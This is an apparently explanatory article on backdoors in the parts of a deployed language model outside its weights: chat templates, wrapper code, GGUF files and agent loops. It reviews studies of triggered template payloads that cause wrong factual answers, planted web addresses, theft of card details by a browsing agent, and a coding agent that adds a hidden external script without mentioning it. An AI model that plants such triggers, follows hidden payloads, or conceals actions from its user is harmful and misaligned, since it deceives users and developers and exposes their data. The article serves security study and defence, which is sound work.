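# Changing a language model's behaviour without changing its weights: backdoors in templates, wrapper code and post-generation logic

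## What runs between a user's message and the model's weights?

A large language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed afterwards, so the same file serves every user. Users reach the weights only through other software. An application adds instructions to the user's message, a small program arranges the conversation in the format the model learned in training, and further code picks words from the model's predictions and tidies up the result. The deployment layer is everything apart from the weights that shapes an answer at run time.

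Anyone who can edit the deployment layer can change what users receive without changing the model's weights. The change can stay inactive until a condition is met, such as a certain phrase appearing in a user's message. Security researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, built backdoors into the program that formats the conversation. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, built theirs into the code that handles the model's text after generation. How either attack is possible depends on the parts of a deployed system and who supplies them.

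### One message, from keyboard to screen

Someone types "How long do I boil an egg?" into a cooking app. The app puts a system prompt before the question, a set of instructions that the user usually never sees: "You help people cook. Keep answers short." Publishers train chat models to give text in the system prompt more authority than the same words from a user. The app now holds two messages, each labelled with a role. *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists the common roles as system, user and assistant (the model itself).

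A language model takes one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, each with its own number) and continues it. Chat models do the same, but their publishers have trained them further on text laid out as conversations. A chat template, a small program often written in a language called Jinja2, converts the list of labelled messages in a chat into a single text that the model can continue. In its simplest form, the template loops over the messages and writes, for each one, a special marker for the speaker's role, then the content, then a marker for the end. The resulting text is called the rendered prompt.

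Hugging Face compares Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which descend from the same base model but use different markers. Mistral's format wraps the user's messages in instruction tags, while Zephyr's puts a label before each speaker's turn. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. The template usually finishes by writing the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering.

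Working templates are much longer than a loop because they also handle tools, reasoning passages, images and sound. The template that ships with Google's Gemma 4 has about 250 lines, according to *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, a May 2026 post by NobodyWho, a developer of an inference engine. An inference engine is software that loads a model file and runs it, such as llama.cpp or vLLM. The engine runs the whole template again each time a message is added to the conversation.

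Templates also add text that nobody in the conversation wrote. AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers*, a guide for customers who bring their own models to Amazon Bedrock, includes a sample template that checks whether the conversation opens with a system message and, if it doesn't, inserts "You are a helpful assistant." Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template* explains that templates can also read the current date, because system messages often need it. Code that inspects the conversation and inserts an instruction is therefore ordinary in a template, and isn't in itself a sign that anything is wrong.

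Next the tokenizer splits the rendered prompt into tokens. The model then uses its weights for the first time, computing from the sequence so far a probability for every token that could come next. The engine chooses one according to the decoding settings, a step known as sampling. It may always take the most likely token, draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, or adjust the probabilities in several steps before drawing. NobodyWho notes that even the order of those steps can make a big difference. The engine adds the chosen token to the end of the sequence, and the process repeats until the model produces the token that marks the end of an answer or the engine reaches a length limit.

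Users rarely receive the model's raw text. Post-generation code first removes the end marker and separates the "thinking" that some models write before they answer. If the model has written a request to use a tool, such as a weather lookup, the code must recognise it and pass it on. The format of these requests differs even between two generations of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, so engine developers write a new parser whenever a new format appears. The application may also filter the text or add a notice to it. The user then sees the answer, "About eight minutes."

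### The same model, a different answer

The whole chain fits in one line. Write *x* for the conversation, *t* for everything that builds the model's input, *f* for the model with its weights, and *g* for everything that processes the model's text afterwards:

output = *g*(*f*(*t*(*x*)))

In the cooking app, *t* covers the system prompt, the template and the tokenizer. *f* takes tokens and returns generated text, and *g* is the post-generation code. Decoding settings don't fit the formula neatly, because sampling happens inside the loop that *f* stands for. They belong to the deployment layer, and someone can change them without changing a weight, so any fair comparison between two deployments has to hold them fixed. If the engine draws tokens at random, *f*(*t*(*x*)) can differ from one run to the next even if nothing has changed, so Fogel and colleagues ran their model tests with the setting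 that always picks the most likely token.

Now suppose only the template changes. The new template, *t*′, adds the sentence "Answer in French." to the system message. The user asks about the egg again and reads "Environ huit minutes." The function *f* has the same weights as before, but it received a different text to continue.

Someone could instead leave *t* alone and replace *g* with new code, *g*′, that appends the line "Recipe help from the Kitchen App" to every answer. The user then reads "About eight minutes. Recipe help from the Kitchen App", but even the text the model generates is the same as before. Comparing the weights before and after either change would show no difference.

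An instruction in *t*′ takes effect only if the model follows it, and a small model might still answer in English. When the model does follow it, it will produce a suitable French sentence for any question. The line from *g*′ appears every time because ordinary code adds it, but such code can do only what its author spelled out, such as appending a line or replacing one string with another. (A wrapper could call a second model to rewrite the text, in which case *g* contains an *f* of its own.) The appended line can also become part of the model's input, because *x* includes the earlier answers when the user asks another question, and the app may store those answers as *g*′ left them.

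Both changes so far affect every user, who would notice the French at once. A backdoor acts only under a certain condition, called the trigger. If *t*′ adds its sentence only when the user's latest message contains the word "egg", then *t*′(*x*) = *t*(*x*) for every conversation without the word. The payload is what the backdoor does, or instructs the model to do, when the condition holds. In this example, it is the instruction to answer in French. Someone who tests the app with a hundred questions about rice gets the same prompts, and so the same answers, as with the clean template. Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered trials in which the attacker's intended result occurs.

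Most earlier research dealt with training-time backdoors, where the attacker stores the behaviour in the weights through poisoned training data, fine-tuning or direct editing. In the formula, that attacker replaces *f* and leaves *t* and *g* unchanged.

### How the parts travel

A publisher who releases a model with open weights usually uploads a repository, a folder containing the weights and other files. The template may be in its own file, `chat_template.jinja`, which anyone with a copy can open and edit as text, or in a field of the tokenizer's configuration file, `tokenizer_config.json`. Sometimes it is in both. In that case, according to AWS, Bedrock uses the separate file and ignores the field, so a reviewer who looked only at the configuration file would read a template that Bedrock never runs.

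Many repositories also contain working code. Arif and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the weights come with start-up scripts, interface code and settings in JSON or YAML, two plain-text formats for storing values. They distinguish the wrapper, the code that builds the input, calls the model and processes its output, from the metadata, which only stores values for that code to read. Settings do nothing until a program loads them, but frameworks load many of them automatically, including those that govern tokenization and decoding. A developer who runs the scripts from a repository is running somebody else's *g* as well as the model.

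GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses, stores a model in a single file instead of a folder. According to ggml's *gguf.md*, the format's specification, the file contains a short header, then metadata stored as named values, then the weights. The metadata includes the model's architecture, the tokenizer's vocabulary and the template, which is a plain string named `tokenizer.chat_template`. A recent addition to the format also makes room for decoding settings. The file does not include the computation graph, which is the list of operations an engine needs to apply the weights to the input. The engine supplies its own graph for each architecture, though GGUF's developers list storing the graph in the file as a possible future extension.

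The GGUF file a person downloads often comes from someone other than the company that trained the model. Publishers typically release weights at full precision, which takes a lot of memory. Eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits each, which an ordinary laptop can hold. Storing weights with fewer bits is called quantization, and according to Hugging Face's *GGUF*, the memory it saves makes large models feasible on local devices. Community members do most of this conversion and upload the results for others.

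According to Fogel and colleagues, in April 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, and GGUF accounted for roughly 89.5% of the quantized models distributed there. Those files contained only 3,130 distinct templates, or about one for every 57 repositories, which suggests that most repackagers reuse an existing template instead of writing their own. The average repository held about ten files, presumably because repackagers tend to offer one model at several levels of precision and because the format allows a large model to span several files.

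Quantization also complicates the phrase "unchanged weights", because it changes the publisher's numbers. The specification allows for this, since the data should be "close or identical" to the original. When Fogel and colleagues report that they left the weights unmodified, they are comparing two versions of the same GGUF file that differ only in their template. A person who has only the altered file cannot expect its weights to match the publisher's release bit for bit, even if the repackager was honest. The file can name the person who quantized it and link to the source model, but these fields are optional, and the repackager fills them in.

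### Who can edit which part

| Position | What a person there can change |
|---|---|
| Publisher, who trains and releases the model | Weights, tokenizer, original template, recommended decoding settings |
| Repackager, who converts and re-uploads it | Anything in the uploaded file, template and weights included; any scripts and settings beside it |
| Deployer, who builds an application on it | System prompt, decoding settings, wrapper and post-generation code; also the template, by replacing it |
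| Hosting company, which runs the model for others | Whatever runs on its own servers, potentially every part |
| Intermediary, who relays requests and answers | Messages on the way in, answers on the way out |

A repackager needs no special skill to swap a template. A Debian Linux manual page documents a standard tool that copies a GGUF file with new metadata and has an option to replace the chat template. The tool has legitimate uses, since some publishers release models with faulty templates or none. Hugging Face encourages people who do not own a model to propose a template for it through a pull request, a suggested edit that the owner can accept or reject.

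Fogel and colleagues assume an attacker who can only repackage the model. This attacker has no access to the training data, no control over the machines that will run the model, and is not present when the user types. The attacker cannot rewrite the deployer's system prompt, but the template determines where that prompt goes in the rendered text and what comes before it.

The deployer has the most control in practice, though many deployers don't use all of it. The llama.cpp server, for example, can load its template from a separate file, so deployers don't have to use the one in the download. Those who use the bundled template unchanged leave part of *t* to the repackager, and those who also run the bundled scripts leave *g* to the repackager as well, which is the situation Arif and colleagues study.

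With a hosted model, the interface determines which steps the deployer controls and which the host controls. A Bedrock customer can send plain messages, and the service applies the uploaded template automatically. The customer can also render the prompt locally and send the finished text, so that the customer controls the template and the host tokenizes the text and runs the model. An intermediary, such as a company that passes an app's requests on to several hosts, cannot change the host's template or the weights. It can still add a sentence to the system prompt, which changes *t* in the formula, or add a line to the answer, which changes *g*.

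## How does a poisoned chat template work, and how reliably?

A backdoor in a chat template only needs to read the conversation and add text to the prompt, which ordinary templates already do. Fogel and colleagues wrote one in fewer than ten lines, adapted it to the formats of seven model families and tested it on eighteen open-weight models.

### The check inside the template

A template receives the whole list of messages before it writes the first word of the prompt, so the last message can determine what goes at the top. On every call, the altered template checks whether the user's latest message contains a certain phrase. If it does, the template adds the attacker's instruction to the system part of the prompt; otherwise it adds nothing. In both cases it writes out the rest of the conversation as usual.

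The egg backdoor in the cooking app adds a sentence to the system message when the user's message mentions an egg. The model then receives "You help people cook. Keep answers short. Answer in French." For a question about rice, it receives only the first two sentences.

Write *u*(*x*) for the latest user message in the conversation *x*, τ for the trigger phrase, π for the payload, and *x* + π for the same conversation with π added to its system message. The altered template is then:

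*t*′(*x*) = *t*(*x* + π), if *u*(*x*) contains τ

*t*′(*x*) = *t*(*x*), otherwise

The second line holds by construction, so answers to questions without the phrase reveal nothing about the backdoor. The first line guarantees only that the instruction reaches the model. Only an experiment can show whether the model follows it, and the result varies between models.

Applications normally store a conversation as a list of messages and render it again for each answer. The payload appears only in the rendered prompt, so the saved conversation contains the question and the French answer but not the instruction that caused it. If the user's next message lacks the phrase, the template adds nothing, but the French answer is still part of the conversation and may influence what the model writes next.

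The attacker isn't there when people use the model, so the trigger has to be something users type on their own. Fogel and colleagues chose short, ordinary phrases, such as "please answer precisely" for factual questions and "include references if relevant" for research. Many training-time backdoors rely on rare tokens or odd strings, which ordinary users would hardly ever type. A common phrase reaches more victims, but a tester is also more likely to type it by accident. An attacker can target one group of users by picking words the group tends to use. A single template can also hold several triggers, each with its own payload.

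In this threat model, the attacker can use only documented features of the template language, so the backdoor does not exploit a programming error. This distinguishes it from templates that break out of the template engine and run code on the user's machine. The attacker's added lines run only if the user's software loads the template from the downloaded file.

### Wrong answers to factual questions

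The phrase might change a model's answers even without a backdoor, and a clumsy edit to the template might worsen its answers in ordinary use. Fogel and colleagues therefore ran every model with the clean template and with the altered one, each with and without the phrase. Only the altered template with the phrase should produce the attacker's result.

In the first experiment, each model answered 500 questions per condition from SQuAD, a standard collection of questions with known answers, for a total of 36,000 answers. The payload was an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Mean accuracy fell from 0.896 with the clean template and no phrase to 0.148 with the altered template and the phrase, a drop of about five-sixths. In the two control conditions, accuracy changed by only 0.017 on average, and by at most 0.060, for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

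When the trigger phrase was absent, the altered template should have scored exactly the same as the clean one, because the model received identical prompts and always picked the most likely token. In the tests with separate figures for each, the scores differ by up to 1.2 percentage points, probably because calculations on parallel hardware don't always give identical results. The equality in the formula applies to the prompts, but the answers can vary slightly between runs.

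The averages for each family show how much the effect varied. The last three columns come from a second experiment, in which the payload was an instruction to include a web address.

| Family (models) | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, triggered | Visible address | Hidden address | Encoded address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (4) | 0.894 | 0.092 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS (1) | 0.758 | 0.044 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
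| Qwen (5) | 0.914 | 0.253 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Mistral (2) | 0.857 | 0.161 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Aya Expanse (1) | 0.952 | 0.066 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Gemma (3) | 0.927 | 0.071 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Phi (2) | 0.886 | 0.195 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

Llama-3.1-70B answered one question in 500 correctly when the trigger was present. The Qwen models were the most resistant overall, but Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy fell to about 0.10, so the other four must have averaged about 0.29.

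The wrong answers quoted in the paper are fluent and close enough to the truth that a reader who didn't know the facts would have no reason to doubt them. Llama-3.1-8B gave 1881 instead of 1884 as the year Nikola Tesla arrived in the United States, named Sydney as the capital of Australia and credited *1984* to Aldous Huxley. The accuracy score can't show how typical these examples are, because it comes from automatic matching against a reference answer, which would also count a refusal or a muddled reply as wrong. The claim that the errors were consistently subtle is supported only by the team's own statement and a handful of examples.

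### A web address in the answer

In the second experiment, a request for references triggered the payload, which gave the model a dummy address to cite. Fogel and colleagues tested the address as ordinary text, inside an HTML comment that a web page wouldn't display, and in Base64, which encodes it as a string of letters and digits. They used 200 questions for each of the first two forms and 100 for the third.

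No model produced the address in any of the three control conditions. With the altered template and the phrase, the mean success rate was 90% for the visible address, 81% for the hidden one and 67% for the encoded one. The paper's headline figure of more than 80% is an average over all three forms, and the rate for the encoded form alone is lower.

Results varied widely between models. Nine of the eighteen produced the visible address every time, but Llama-3.2-1B did so in only 39% of cases. For the hidden address, the rates ranged from 50% (Gemma-2-9B) to 100%. Llama-3.1-8B never produced the encoded address, while GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B produced it every time. An attacker who poisons a file without testing it on the target model could easily end up with a backdoor that doesn't work.

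All eighteen rates for the encoded form are multiples of 0.2, whereas 100 separate questions should produce some values such as 0.73. All the rates for the hidden form are multiples of 0.05. Perhaps the team used fewer distinct questions than the totals suggest, or rounded the results. Either way, the published confidence intervals are probably too narrow for these two forms, because they treat every trial as independent. For nearly every model, the difference from the zero rate in the control conditions is large enough to remain clear with wider intervals.

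### Four engines, and where each gets its template

Fogel and colleagues repeated both experiments with three models on four inference engines: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Each cell in the table shows accuracy with the altered template and the phrase, followed by the rate at which the address appeared, for all three forms together.

| Model | llama.cpp | Ollama | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
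| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.072 / 0.580 | 0.076 / 0.545 | 0.044 / 0.670 | 0.024 / 0.640 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 / 1.000 | 0.092 / 0.950 | 0.084 / 1.000 | 0.038 / 0.960 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.026 / 0.832 | 0.036 / 0.880 | 0.028 / 0.790 | 0.020 / 0.840 |

The address rates differ from those of llama.cpp by about four percentage points on average and by nine at most. Fogel and colleagues argue that the rates had to be similar because the template alters the prompt before the engine starts computing. Each engine therefore receives the same poisoned prompt, and the choice of engine gives no protection.

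The argument holds for any engine that runs the template in the file. Whether an engine does so depends on the software and its configuration. For one later experiment, the team started llama.cpp's server with Jinja template evaluation switched on. A server that loads its template from a separate file would ignore the altered one.

The developers of vLLM recommend that people who run a GGUF file use the original model's tokenizer, because converting the one in the GGUF file is slow and prone to bugs. The chat template is normally distributed with the tokenizer, so a deployer who follows this advice presumably gets the publisher's template too, and a template that a repackager has poisoned in the GGUF file never runs.

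Ollama differs more from the others. According to Ollama's *Template* documentation page, the engine builds prompts with the Go programming language's template system, while the templates in GGUF files are in Jinja. When a user imports a GGUF file, Ollama can read the Jinja template and use it to set up a suitable Go template for the model. Hugging Face also lets people run the GGUF files on its site in Ollama with a single command, and it publishes a converter, *@huggingface/ollama-utils*, that translates Jinja templates into the Go format.

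An added condition may not survive this step. In a forum thread, *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a user complaining about a model's odd behaviour describes downloading a repackaged Gemma 4 model through Hugging Face. The site displayed the model's long template, but Ollama received only a few lines that handled a system message, a user message and an answer. The same simplification would have removed a backdoor along with the legitimate features. This is a single report, and newer versions of Ollama may treat templates differently. Ollama's *Improved performance and model support with GGUF* announced wider support for GGUF files in version 0.30.

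Fogel and colleagues don't explain how they gave the altered template to Ollama. The instruction clearly reached the model, since the results are so close to those from llama.cpp. But the study doesn't establish that someone who downloads a poisoned GGUF file and runs it in Ollama in the usual way would be exposed. Ollama's Go templates also support conditionals, so an attacker could write a backdoor for them, but it would be a different file from the one in the study. A forum answer, *What Is the Right Way to Configure GGUF Models?*, gives a command for checking what Ollama has stored for a model, `ollama show --modelfile`.

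### From custom assistants to templates

Hidden instructions with a trigger are older than template attacks. Companies such as OpenAI and Google let people write instructions for a general model and share the result as a custom assistant, whose users normally can't read the instructions. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, credit Zhang and colleagues (2024) with the first backdoors of this kind. The trigger in those attacks was a word, a sentence structure or a meaning. Two other attacks, BadChain and DarkMind, target models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

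The builder of a custom assistant writes the system prompt and so needs no further access. Guo and Cai, in *System Prompt Poisoning* (2025), considered an attacker who changes the system prompt of somebody else's deployment. Fogel and colleagues conclude from that work that an attacker can persistently control a model's behaviour by changing its context, without touching its training. Such an attacker must still gain access to the deployment.

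A poisoned template removes that requirement, because the victim installs it. In July 2025 Pillar Security, the company where Fogel and Cohen work, published a report on poisoned templates in GGUF files. The experiments with eighteen models followed in 2026.

### BadTemplate: a rule in every prompt

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadTemplate*, also hide an instruction in the template, but their template doesn't check anything. It adds the same rule to the system prompt of every conversation. The rule tells the model that if a sentence contains a certain word, it should give the sentence a certain label. With ρ for this rule, the template is simply:

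*t*″(*x*) = *t*(*x* + ρ), for every *x*

BadTemplate uses nearly the same wording as the word-level rule that Chen and colleagues quote from Zhang's attack on custom assistants, but puts it in the chat template instead.

The model now has to check for the trigger itself, which makes the backdoor easier to find. A developer who prints the rendered prompt for any question will see the rule, including the trigger and the intended result. With the template of Fogel and colleagues, the rendered prompt shows no sign of the backdoor unless the trigger phrase is present, so the developer would have to read the template or happen to type the phrase.

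The second cost is reliability. For the attack to succeed, the model must notice the trigger and then obey:

P(success) = P(notices) × P(obeys, having noticed)

When ordinary code searches for an exact phrase, the first factor is 1. A model can miss the trigger or, unlike *t*′, apply the rule when the trigger is absent.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on five classification tasks. The trigger was either the meaningless word "cf" or the sentence "I watched this movie", placed at the beginning of the text. The system prompt described the task, and the conversation included four correctly labelled examples from each class before the text to be labelled. The six open models were Llama-3.1 in two sizes, DeepSeek-7B, Yi-1.5-34B, Mistral-Small and Phi-3.5-mini. The team also tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp through their providers, and classed all three as closed,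 although DeepSeek has published the weights of its model. They couldn't change the templates of these three models, so they put the rule into the system prompt instead. Those results show that the models follow the rule, but they don't test a poisoned template.

The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across both triggers. The third column gives the rate a perfectly accurate model would reach if it ignored the rule.

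| Task | Classes | Rule ignored | Six open models | Three closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 2 | 50% | 47–100% | 100% |
| SMS, spam | 2 | 50% | 55–100% | 100% |
| AGNews, news topics | 4 | 25% | 49–100% | 100% |
| DBPedia, kinds of things | 14 | 7% | 29–94% | 99.9–100% |
| Amazon, product types | 6 | 17% | 6–79% | 91–100% |

The third column matters because each test set contains equal numbers of texts from every class, including the class that the attacker wants. On a task with two classes, half the texts deserve the target label anyway. Let *c* be that share and *s* the share of the other texts that the rule turns to the target label. If the model goes on labelling the target class correctly, then:

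success rate = *c* + (1 − *c*)*s*

With the word trigger, Phi-3.5-mini scored 64.75% on the spam task and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5% on DBPedia. In both cases *s* is just under 0.30, so the rule changed about the same share of the labels it could change, even though the attacker's score was nearly twice as high in the first.

Some open models followed the rule almost perfectly. With the word trigger, Llama-3.1-70B's success rate was 99.6% on film reviews, 100% on spam and nearly 100% on news topics, and its accuracy on ordinary texts stayed within a percentage point of normal. But on the product task, its success rate was only 36% with the word trigger and 13% with the sentence trigger. In four of the sixty combinations of open model, task and trigger, the success rate was no better than if the model had ignored the rule.

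Wang and colleagues found that success tends to fall as the number of classes rises. Text length may matter more, since Llama-3.1-70B did far worse with the word trigger on Amazon texts, which average 92 words, than on DBPedia texts, which average 56, even though DBPedia has more than twice as many classes. The team's other tests on this model also suggest that it sometimes misses the trigger. Success was highest with the trigger at the end of the text and lowest with it in the middle, whereas a string comparison finds a phrase equally well anywhere.

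A high success rate can be misleading without the model's accuracy on ordinary messages. On the spam task with the word trigger, Mistral-Small gave the target label to 99.75% of the triggered messages, but its accuracy on ordinary messages fell from 77.25% to 51.75%. A model that gave every message the target label would score 100% on the first measure and 50% on the second. Mistral-Small apparently came close to doing this, so the trigger made hardly any difference, and anyone who used the classifier would soon have noticed that it no longer worked.

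Wang and colleagues compared BadTemplate with an older attack that places poisoned examples in the conversation. BadTemplate beat it easily, because the older attack rarely did much better than a rule the model ignored would. They didn't test Zhang's instruction attack, which is the most similar to their own, so it remains unclear how much of BadTemplate's advantage comes from the template and how much from stating the rule outright.

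Leaving the check to the model does help an attacker who wants a trigger based on meaning, because a model can often detect whether a message is about medicine or sounds angry. Template code can compare strings but can't make these distinctions. Zhang's meaning-based triggers relied on the model's ability to do so.

The two studies don show which design works better, because they used different tasks and mostly different models, and one measured wrong answers while the other measured labels. A fair comparison would use the same model and payload and change only which component checks for the trigger.

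### Are more obedient models easier to exploit?

A template backdoor puts an instruction where models have learned to obey instructions, rather than exploiting a weakness in their reasoning. A model that follows instructions more faithfully should therefore also follow the attacker's more faithfully. From their results, Fogel and colleagues infer that a more capable model would make the risk worse, and Wang and colleagues expect their attack to grow stronger as models improve.

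The reasoning is plausible, and some of the results support it. Larger Llama models produced the visible address more often, with the rate rising from 0.39 at one billion weights to 0.64 at three billion, 0.85 at eight billion and 1.00 at seventy billion. BadTemplate worked on the three closed models in at least 91% of cases on every task, while its results on the open models varied widely.

Other results from the same experiments don't fit the idea that the attack works better on more capable models. For the encoded address, the four Llama models scored 0.80, 0.60, 0.00 and 0.80 in order of size, so the smallest did as well as the largest. The older Phi-3.1-mini produced the visible address more often than Phi-4-mini (0.98 against 0.77). On the Amazon task with the word trigger, BadTemplate succeeded 79% of the time with DeepSeek-7B and 36% of the time with Llama-3.1-70B, which is a much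 better classifier.

Neither team measured instruction-following in a way that could settle the matter. Fogel and colleagues refer to SORRY-Bench, which tests whether models refuse unsafe requests. A model that refuses more of these requests complies with its publisher's policy but follows fewer of its users' instructions. An early version of the paper listed five models with SORRY-Bench ratings of high or very high and success rates between 0.92 and 1.00. Because the list included no low-rated models, it could not show a correlation. The revised paper cites a table for this comparison, but that table contains refusal rates from a different experiment.

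Model size is not a good substitute for a measure of obedience, because larger models also know more and copy text more accurately. A model can invent a convincing wrong answer only if it has some idea of what a right one would look like. BadTemplate also requires the model to spot the trigger, which takes skill as much as obedience. The closed models differ from the open ones in training, size and how they received the rule, and any of these could explain the gap between the two groups.

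Fogel and colleagues say that the correlation they found doesn't establish a cause. To look for one, researchers could run the same poisoned template on a single model at successive stages of its instruction training and measure how well it follows harmless system instructions at each stage. They would also need to test newer models, because the study used second-generation Gemma models and the family has since reached its fourth generation. Publishers could also train a model to follow its deployer's legitimate instructions closely and still refuse an order to deceive the user. If that worked, a model could follow instructions well without being more vulnerable, and neither experiment rules this out.

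## What can a poisoned template do when the model uses tools?

An agent is a program that lets a model act through tools such as a browser or a command line. Because an agent turns some of the model's text into actions, an instruction hidden in the template can make it send data or change a file before anyone has read an answer. When the model only produces text, a reader can still doubt a wrong date or ignore an odd web address.

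### The template runs at every step

A model only writes text, so it can't use a tool by itself. As Hugging Face's *Tool use* explains, the model writes a request, and other code carries it out and adds the result to the conversation. The template then renders the longer conversation, and the model continues it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, which repeats it until the model writes a message for the user instead of another request. This may take hundreds of tool calls.

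Suppose the cooking app has a tool that looks up recipes, and a user asks for "something quick for breakfast". The template finds no "egg" in the message and adds nothing. The model requests a search, the app adds an omelette recipe to the conversation, and the template runs again. If it searches the newest message of any kind, it now finds "egg" in the recipe, though the user never typed this trigger, and adds "Answer in French."

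Only the condition in the earlier formula changes, because this template searches the latest message from any source instead of the latest user message. The latest message changes with every step, so the payload can be in the prompt for one step and gone by the next.

Even a template that searches only user messages may find text the user didn't write, because the agent program assigns a role to each piece of text. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes browsing agents as repeatedly looking at the current page and taking an action. A published copy of the code of Browser Use, an open-source browsing agent, puts the user's task, the agent's history and the elements of the current page into a single message with the user role. With this code, the template cannot easily distinguish a label on a checkout form from something the user typed.

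### A purchase and a web application

Fogel and colleagues tried the attack on two open-source agent programs without modifying either one. In the first demonstration, Browser Use, running on Qwen3-14B, had to buy two items from a mock shop with invented card details. When a pair of trigger labels appeared on the payment form, the template added an instruction to run a script that would send the buyer's details to a server the team controlled.

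This worked in all four trials. The server received the buyer's name, email, address and full card details before the agent filled in any fields. The agent then completed the form, placed the order and reported success. A user watching the page would have seen an ordinary purchase, although the agent's record of its actions contained the extra call. In three other trials with the altered template, the agent was asked to research and recommend a T-shirt without going to checkout, and the server received nothing.

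The second demonstration used OpenHands, a software engineering agent, with the model CodeScout-14B. In five trials without the trigger, the agent built a web application, and the team found nothing unusual in the files. In five trials with the trigger, the developer asked the agent to "make it production ready". The agent restructured the project and updated its documentation as requested. It also added a line that made the application load a script from the team's server, and didn't mention that line when it explained its changes.

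The added line stays in the application even if the developer later deletes the model. The script runs when anyone opens the page, so the attack can reach people who have never used the model. In the demonstration, the script collected some session data and a login token for the developer's programming environment. That token would normally be in the developer's own browser, so its theft is probably stronger evidence of a risk to developers than to their customers.

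Four successes in four trials and five in five show that the attack can work from start to finish, but they don't give a reliable success rate. An attack that worked half the time would have about a 6% chance of succeeding in all four trials and a 3% chance in all five. For one that worked 70% of the time, the chances would be about 24% and 17%. Each set also repeated one task with one model, so the trials may have been nearly identical. If the model always picked the most likely token, as in the other experiments, the repetitions add little evidence.

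The untriggered browsing trials are also a weak control because they changed the task as well as removing the trigger. A clean model could hardly have contacted the team's server by chance, since only the payload contained the server's address. But Fogel and colleagues also claim that a triggered purchase looks the same to the user as a clean one, and they report no purchase made with the clean template for comparison.

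Their instructions for repeating the purchase also have llama.cpp's server load the altered template from a separate file instead of the GGUF file. The demonstration therefore shows what the template can do once it runs, but not that a victim's software would load it from a downloaded GGUF file.

### Two benchmarks

To measure success rates, the team tested Mistral-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B on two standard collections of agent tasks. One of them, *AgentDojo* (2024), has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, a bank and a travel service. It was built to study prompt injection, an attack in which text from outside, such as an email, contains instructions that the model then follows. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that after each run, fixed checks on the simulated accounts determine whether, for example,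 money has moved, so no language model has to judge the result.

Fogel and colleagues moved the attacker's instruction from the data into the template and appended the trigger "Please complete this task carefully" to the user's request. The table gives the attack success rate in each setting, then the share of user tasks the agent completed with the clean template and with the backdoor triggered.

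| Model | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | All | User's task, clean | User's task, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 0.786 | 0.705 | 0.651 | 0.223 | 0.609 | 0.350 | 0.157 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.760 | 0.617 | 0.868 | 0.612 | 0.689 | 0.544 | 0.340 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.339 | 0.101 | 0.250 | 0.252 | 0.192 | 0.582 | 0.427 |

Without the trigger, the attacker's goal was met in at most 0.8% of runs for any model in any setting.

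In the purchase example, the agent did what both the attacker and the user wanted. The last two columns show that an attack can also stop the agent from completing the user's task. On AgentDojo, Mistral-8B completed less than half as many user tasks as before, and a user whose task remains undone may start to ask why. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that AgentDojo's own attacks sometimes overwrite information the task needs, such as the bill the user wants to pay. A payload in the system message doesn't overwrite anything, so that flaw can't explain this drop.

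When the trigger was absent, all three models also completed fewer user tasks with the altered template. The drop was 3.3 points for two of them and 7.4 for Qwen3-8B. Since the prompts were again identical, the team attributes the differences to variation between runs. Such variation changes scores more when there are few tasks. Qwen3-8B's Slack score, for example, fell from 0.762 to 0.571 because it completed 12 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks instead of 16.

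The other benchmark, *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), covers ten agent roles in fields such as finance and medicine. The attacker gives the agent an extra tool and succeeds if the agent uses it. In the template version, the payload told the model to prefer that tool. Mistral-8B used it in 1.7% of runs with the clean template and in 83.0% with the backdoor triggered. For Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 6.2% to 15.8%.

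GPT-OSS-20B went from 17.2% to 33.5%. The model often chose the attacker's tool with no instruction at all, probably because the tool's description sounded useful. If those 17.2% of runs would have gone the same way regardless, the payload changed the outcome in about a fifth of the rest:

(0.335 − 0.172) / (1 − 0.172) ≈ 0.20

The same model had the highest success rate of the three on AgentDojo, so a model's rate on one kind of task doesn't reliably predict its rate on another. For their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can add a malicious tool to the agent's toolkit, for instance through a third-party platform. A repackager who controls only the template would have to use the tools already there, as in the purchase.

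Fogel and colleagues report 3,868 episodes across the two benchmarks, with 2,268 on AgentDojo and 1,600 on Agent Security Bench. These totals are four conditions multiplied by the number of runs they give for one model in one condition, which is 567 on AgentDojo and 400 on Agent Security Bench. The full count must be higher, since their results for Agent Security Bench alone list almost 7,000 runs, including the tests of defences.

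### Did Qwen3-8B resist the attack?

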